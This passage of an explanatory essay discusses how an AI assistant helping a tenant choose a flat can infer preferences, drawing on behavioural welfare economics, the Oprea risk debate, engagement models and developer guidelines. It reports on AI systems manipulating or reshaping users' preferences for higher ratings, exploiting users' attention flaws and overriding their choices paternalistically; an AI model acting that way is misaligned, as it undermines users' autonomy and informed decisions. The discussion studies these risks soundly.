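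The system can estimate how much an answer from the tenant is worth. After the two choices in the earlier example, it gave a probability of 24% to a rate of 6 euros a minute, at which flat B is better by 50 euros a month. Flat A is better at the other two rates it considered, and without asking, it would choose A. A perfectly reliable answer would save 50 euros in 24% of cases, or about 12 euros a month. Five minutes of the tenant's time costs 1.25 euros at 15 euros an hour, so the question seems well worth asking. If the choice were between train tickets and the wrong one would lose only 1 euro, the same answer would be worth 24 cents, slightly less than a minute of the tenant's time.

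The tenant's answers aren't perfectly reliable, though. Suppose the assistant asks "A or B?", the tenant answers with the same β of 0.02 as before, and the assistant follows the answer. It will sometimes avoid the wrong flat and sometimes give up the right one, for a net gain of only about 30 cents a month. If a clearer comparison doubles β to 0.04, the gain rises to about 7.60 euros a month, so for this choice most of the gain comes from the clearer comparison.

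Asking is also not enough if the assistant then ignores what it knows, as many shopping agents did in *EComAgentBench*. That test and Visa's measured the agents, not their customers' patience. If frequent requests lead people to approve without reading, each unnecessary request makes the necessary ones less effective, because e rises for every request.

An assistant can make fewer requests by asking for a rule instead of a decision. The tenant can answer "May I book any refundable train under 40 euros?" once, in a few seconds, and the answer covers choices where a mistake is easy to undo. The assistant should still ask every time before committing to a lease, because a lease binds the tenant for a year.

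## Which choices show what a person wants

Suppose a tenant tells an AI assistant on Monday that every flat must be within 30 minutes of work, then on Friday asks to view a cheap one an hour away. The assistant has to decide whether the new request replaces the rule, is an exception to it or is a lapse. Economists have a similar problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off, because they usually measure this by what people would choose. Behavioural welfare economics studies how to make such judgements when people's choices conflict or look mistaken.

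### A rule that never overrules a choice

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a standard based on choices alone. The standard ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available.

Bernheim and Rangel separate the options from the "ancillary conditions" of a choice, such as the order of a list, the default or the time of day. These conditions may affect what the person picks, but someone choosing on the person's behalf would ignore them. To tell the two apart, Bernheim and Rangel ask what would change if somebody else made the decision. A red car is still red when an assistant picks it, so its colour is part of the option. Being tired when choosing is an ancillary condition because it describes the person who chooses.

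Suppose the tenant's choices fit a trade-off rate of 6 euros a minute after reading a bank statement and 12 euros a minute after a crowded train journey. The tenant chooses flat B in the first mood and flat A in the second, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks neither above the other. The tenant would choose flat C, at 950 euros with a 20-minute commute, over both in either mood, so the rule ranks it above A and B. A tenant with incomplete preferences, spanning rates from 6 to 12 euros a minute, would rank the flats the same way, but Bernheim and Rangel reach this ranking without claiming anything about the tenant's mind.

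The rule can't give an assistant a circular ranking. Suppose it ranked X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. When all three are on offer, the tenant has to pick one. If the tenant picks Y, they have chosen it while X was available, so the rule can't rank X above Y. The same argument applies if the tenant picks X or Z. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other standard that always respects choices can rank more pairs than theirs.

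However, the rule often gives no answer. In one example, someone picks strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but leaves with nothing when there are thirty. These choices don't show whether strawberry or nothing is the best option from the thirty. The tenant who plans to wait for a larger refund but then takes the smaller one early also gives conflicting guidance.

Random mistakes are a bigger problem for an AI system. With a β of 0.02 and no default tendency, a tenant rejects a flat that is better by 200 euros a month about 1.8% of the time. Over 100 such choices, the tenant has an 84% chance of taking the worse flat at least once, and after that the rule no longer ranks the two. Bernheim and Rangel consider ignoring rare exceptions but see conceptual problems with this.

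An observer applying the rule may discard choices in which the person misunderstood the options. American visitors to Britain, for example, often step into the road after looking only to the left, though they know that traffic comes from the right. This shows inattention rather than a wish to be hit. Evidence that a person's attention, memory or forecasting failed can justify discarding a choice. Doing so can only add to the pairs of options that the rule ranks.

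Asking a person which of two conflicting choices should count helps less than it seems to, because the answer is another choice made under particular conditions. If the assistant asks in November whether to follow the tenant's plan for the December refund or the tenant's wishes on the day, the tenant is answering before the money arrives, just as when making the plan. Those conditions favour the plan.

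### Correcting the mistakes

Many economists try to work out what a person would have chosen if they had made no errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this approach "preference purification", a name they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. They trace much of its influence to Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who recommend "nudges", or ways of presenting options that steer people without removing any of the options. Sunstein and Thaler call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. This standard requires more than the deliberative preference, which requires only complete information.

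Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker turned the idea into a calculation. They imagine a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey about risky treatments. The doctor first fits those answers to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk, in which people distort probabilities and give losses extra weight. The doctor then removes both effects and chooses the treatment with the highest expected utility.

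Correcting for how a person weighs probabilities can reverse an agent's decision. Suppose a tenant would accept 17 euros for a claim that has a 90% chance of paying 25. If money has a constant value to the tenant, the tenant is treating 90% as if it were 68%. An agent that reproduces this weighting will sell the claim for 18 euros, while one that corrects it will value the claim at 22.50 euros and refuse that offer.

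Unlike Bernheim and Rangel's rule, this method can rank every pair of options. But it requires assuming which parts of the tenant's behaviour are errors and which are tastes, and Mindermann and Armstrong showed that no amount of behaviour can justify that assumption.

### Is there a rational person inside?

Infante and colleagues object that purification models a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. On this model, removing the shell's faults would reveal the agent's true preferences. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think such an agent exists.

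In one experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had been given the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. Both groups could go home with either the mug or money, so the difference looks irrational, but the experiment doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

They also imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but makes no errors of attention, memory, calculation or self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would bring and how much good the fruit would do. If those facts don't settle which is better, SuperReasoner can follow Joe's inclination to take whatever is at the front without making a mistake in reasoning. In that case, Joe's preference would depend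 just as much on the display if his errors were removed.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their preferences are coherent. If purification aims only at structural rationality, it doesn't need a flawless reasoner inside the person. This answers the complaint about psychology, but it doesn't settle which coherent set of preferences to pick. A person would be coherent whether they always valued the mug at $3.12 or always valued it at $7.12.

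The objection is weaker when an outside fact determines which option is better. Infante and colleagues accept that a household that pays more than it needs to for the same electricity has probably made a mistake. An assistant can also treat a misread travel time as a mistake, but it has much weaker grounds for "correcting" a tenant's trade-off from 6 euros a minute to 12.

### Reasons and roles instead of preferences

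If preferences are this unsettled, they may be the wrong target for an AI system. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role. Under this view, a general assistant should do what a good assistant would do. The paper also argues that the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards.

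Edelman and colleagues add that the economists' repairs already depend on such standards. Somebody has to decide what counts as full information or as an ancillary condition, and a ranking of options can't settle that. Researchers who train AI systems have mostly left the matter open. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and used preferences as a stand-in.

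A letting assistant's role can determine much of what it should do without any estimate of the tenant's trade-off rate. A good assistant discloses its commissions, checks the notice period and doesn't invent deadlines. But these duties don't determine whether this tenant should pay 200 euros to save 25 minutes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow some use of learned reward functions in narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on one scale, and choosing between two flats may be such a task. Their proposal therefore works better as a limit on how an assistant uses the tenant's preferences than as a replacement for them.

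### Risk attitudes without risk

Whether an agent should reproduce a pattern in people's choices or correct it depends partly on what causes the pattern. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tests the best-known patterns in choices between gambles. People tend to pay more than the average payoff for a small chance of a gain and less than the average payoff for a large chance. With losses, both tendencies reverse, which makes a "fourfold pattern". People also show loss aversion, refusing a 50-50 bet unless the possible gain is well above the possible loss. Prospect theory was built to explain these patterns, which many economists interpret as attitudes to risk.

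Participants in the experiment saw descriptions of 100 boxes. In one task, 90 boxes held 25 dollars each and 10 were empty. The lottery version paid the contents of one box picked at random. The "mirror" version paid the average of all the boxes, which is 22.50 dollars for certain. A person who values the mirror at any other amount is making a mistake, however they feel about risk.

In the main version, 184 people valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors. The fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who showed these patterns more strongly with mirrors also tended to show them more strongly with lotteries (the correlation was 0.62). By Oprea's classification, 59% of people showed the patterns at least as strongly without risk as with it, and 14% showed them only when there was risk. Among students playing for five times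 the money, the fourfold pattern was 82% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong.

Oprea concludes that the patterns are largely mistakes people make when something is hard to value, and that they should not guide welfare judgements or policy design. On this view, the agent should keep the claim worth 22.50 euros and ignore the tenant's price of 17 euros.

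In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) attribute Oprea's results to a confusing experiment instead. Three quarters of the participants made at least one error in the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median person priced the mirrors correctly and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn reports on the research blog Data Colada that 21% of Oprea's participants valued a smaller chance of a prize above a larger one, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

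Careless answers can also look like the fourfold pattern. Someone who names amounts between 0 and 25 dollars at random will average 12.50 dollars for every prospect, which is far too much for a 10% chance of 25 dollars and far too little for a 90% chance.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the critics' result depends on using the median. In the same careful quarter of participants, the average valuation of mirrors still leans clearly toward prospect theory, and errors with mirrors still correlate with deviations in lotteries. Oprea adds that the questions were meant to train participants, whose error rate fell sharply as they answered them.

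About 75% of the deviations in the careful group went the way prospect theory predicts, but this is weak evidence of a shared way of thinking about complex things. In the tasks for the fourfold pattern, random answers would go that way about 82% of the time, because most of the scale lies on that side of the correct value. The critics' median shows only that no more than half of the careful group valued a typical mirror too high and no more than half valued it too low, so there could still be many errors that lean one way. The evidence fits a mixture in which some people misjudge the value of anything that is hard to value and others dislike or seek risk, but it doesn't establish how large each group is.

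An agent that acts for one person can look for the cause in that person. For example, it could check that the tenant understands the difference between the claim and its mirror, "90% of 25 euros, for certain", and then ask the tenant to value both.

| Tenant's value for the mirror (euros) | Tenant's value for the claim (euros) | Part that is a mistake (euros) | Part that may be dislike of risk (euros) |
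| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17.00 | 17.00 | 5.50 | 0 |
| 20.00 | 17.00 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| 22.50 | 17.00 | 0 | 5.50 |

The agent should correct the first tenant and has good reason to respect the third. Mistake and preference are harder to separate in the second tenant's choice, because risk may itself make the claim more difficult to value.

Even a real dislike of risk may not carry over to many small decisions. If the agent holds 100 independent claims like this one, selling them all at 18 euros each brings 1,800 euros. Keeping them brings 2,250 euros on average, with less than one chance in 100,000 of getting under 1,800. A tenant who would sell each claim separately might well want to keep the whole set, so the agent should describe the set to the tenant before selling all 100 claims at that price.

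### More engagement, less benefit

Conflicting wants can also mislead a system designed to help. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model a platform that is meant to make its users happy but can measure only how much they use it. Each user has an impulsive side, which cares only about the next item, and a reflective side, which looks ahead. The user carries on if the next item tempts the impulsive side, and otherwise the reflective side decides whether to continue.

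To see what goes wrong in a simplified case, suppose a person opens a video app for one clip, which is worth 1 euro to the reflective side. Every further clip is worth 5 cents less than what the person would otherwise do with the time. After each clip, the person impulsively watches another with probability p, so the expected number of extra clips is p/(1 − p).

| Chance of being drawn on | Average clips per visit | Value of the visit (euros) |
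| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.55 |
| 95% | 20 | 0.05 |
| 96% | 25 if the person opens the app | −0.20 |

As the feed gets more tempting, viewing rises twentyfold while the benefit almost disappears. At 96%, a person who foresees what will happen stops opening the app, and viewing falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues derive the same sequence in their model, where engagement rises steadily until users suddenly quit.

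More viewing is sometimes good for the person. If the app instead offered ten clips that were each worth 1 euro, and nothing tempted the person to keep watching afterwards, they would also watch ten clips, but the visit would be worth 10 euros instead of 55 cents. The platform can't distinguish these cases by counting clips. The decision to open the app is better evidence because the person's reflective side makes it, but it shows only that a visit is worth more than nothing. A system could learn more by asking people the next morning whether they were glad they had watched.

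### When the system changes what people want

The person's wants stay the same in the video example, but over months an AI system may change what someone wants. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that even the act of choosing can change wants. After a choice, people often come to value the option they took more highly and the one they rejected less, especially if their initial preference was weak. A tenant who couldn't rank flats A and B may therefore be pleased with whichever one the assistant picked, so the tenant's satisfaction is poor evidence that the assistant picked well.

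Ordinary training assumes that a person's reward function stays fixed. If an AI system can influence that function, training may reward the system for making people easier to satisfy. Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this incentive in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024).

Suppose an assistant plans the tenant's evenings. It can keep arranging dinners with friends, spend a month trying to get the tenant to like a very long television series, or encourage the tenant to join a choir, which the tenant expects to dislike but would come to love.

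| Plan | Score by the tenant's present tastes | Score by the tastes the tenant ends up with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dinners with friends | 6 | 6 |
| The television series | 2 | 9 |
| The choir | 2 | 9 |

An assistant that maximises the ratings it will eventually receive has equal reason to push the choir and the series. An assistant that uses only the tenant's present tastes rejects both, as does one that requires approval before and after the change. The choir and the series have identical scores, so no rule based on those scores can allow the choir and forbid the series.

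Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change, and found that each either permits influence people wouldn't want or is too cautious. Having the system plan less far ahead helps somewhat because it gains less from changing people's later preferences, but it can still change them by accident.

Kanwal and Tran propose judging how a preference changes. They describe preferences as layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. They want changes to be coherent, endorsed on reflection, based on sound information, protected from manipulation and empowering. These criteria could distinguish the choir from the series if, for instance, the assistant openly told the tenant why the choir was worth trying but created the taste for the series by playing the next episode automatically.

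Endorsement on reflection is an unreliable test by itself, because the system may have changed the values the person reflects with. Someone who has come to love the series may sincerely approve of how it happened. The tenant could instead approve a proposed change in advance and set a date to reconsider it. This gives the tenant a say before their tastes change without ruling out every new taste, although some changes are hard to undo by then.

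### What developers ask of their models

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to attend to a person's immediate request, the deeper goal behind it and the unstated standards a good answer should meet. It also asks Claude to give weight to the person's long-term wellbeing while respecting their right to make decisions about their own life.

In its Model Spec, revised during 2025, OpenAI asks the model to help with the task at hand in most cases. If the conversation seems to conflict with the user's broader, long-term goals, the model should say so briefly and respectfully, then respect the user's decision once they understand the concern.

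Suppose a tenant says they want to be home before their daughter's bedtime, then asks for the cheapest flat, which is an hour and a half from work. Under both Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents, a model should mention the conflict and then help with whatever the tenant decides. Anthropic wants Claude itself to care about the tenant's wellbeing, whereas OpenAI ties the warning to the tenant's goals. The difference is small, because the Model Spec has the model assume by default that users' long-term goals include learning, self-improvement and truth-seeking.

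Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for working code without wanting to learn to write it. It doesn't want Claude to encourage engagement that isn't in the person's interest. OpenAI discourages model behaviour that could isolate users or make them emotionally dependent. When a legal activity endangers only the person who asks for help with it, Anthropic wants Claude to lean towards respecting that person's autonomy.

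Edelman and colleagues criticise such written principles because they leave the model to interpret words like "wellbeing" without an account of what values are. The phrase "endorse on reflection" has the same problem as purification, since somebody must decide how much reflection is enough and what the person should know while reflecting. The documents give better guidance on procedure, because an instruction to voice a concern and then accept the answer works even if the model has misjudged what the tenant wants.

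### The charge of paternalism

An assistant that treats a choice as a mistake can replace the person's judgement with its own or its developer's. This is more worrying in a system that serves millions of people, because one view of what is good for them would affect all their choices.

Sunstein and Thaler reply that some steering is unavoidable. In their best-known example, the director of a cafeteria has to put the food in some order, and the order affects what customers take. If the customers have no firm preferences for the director to follow, she may as well choose the order she thinks is best for them. An assistant that lists flats is in the same position, since one flat has to come first.

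The reply shows that an assistant will influence the tenant, but not that the assistant knows which influence is best. Infante and colleagues point out that the argument starts with preferences that depend on the display, then assumes that people also have better, underlying preferences that don't. Unlike the cafeteria director, the assistant can let each tenant decide how to sort the list.

How the assistant intervenes also matters. Hausman and the philosopher Brynn Welch distinguish rational persuasion, which leaves people in control of their decisions, from exploiting flaws in their thinking, even for their own good. An assistant that shows both travel times next to the rents is using rational persuasion, but one that puts flat B on the second page because tenants seldom look there is exploiting such a flaw, even if A would suit the tenant better.

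Bernheim and Rangel accept paternalism when nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, as with advanced dementia or very young children. They suggest basing decisions for such people on the choices of similar people whose judgement is sound. A tenant who breaks their own 30-minute travel limit on a Friday is far from that condition. The assistant should book the viewing, mention that the journey takes an hour, and ask whether the limit still applies to the rest of the search.
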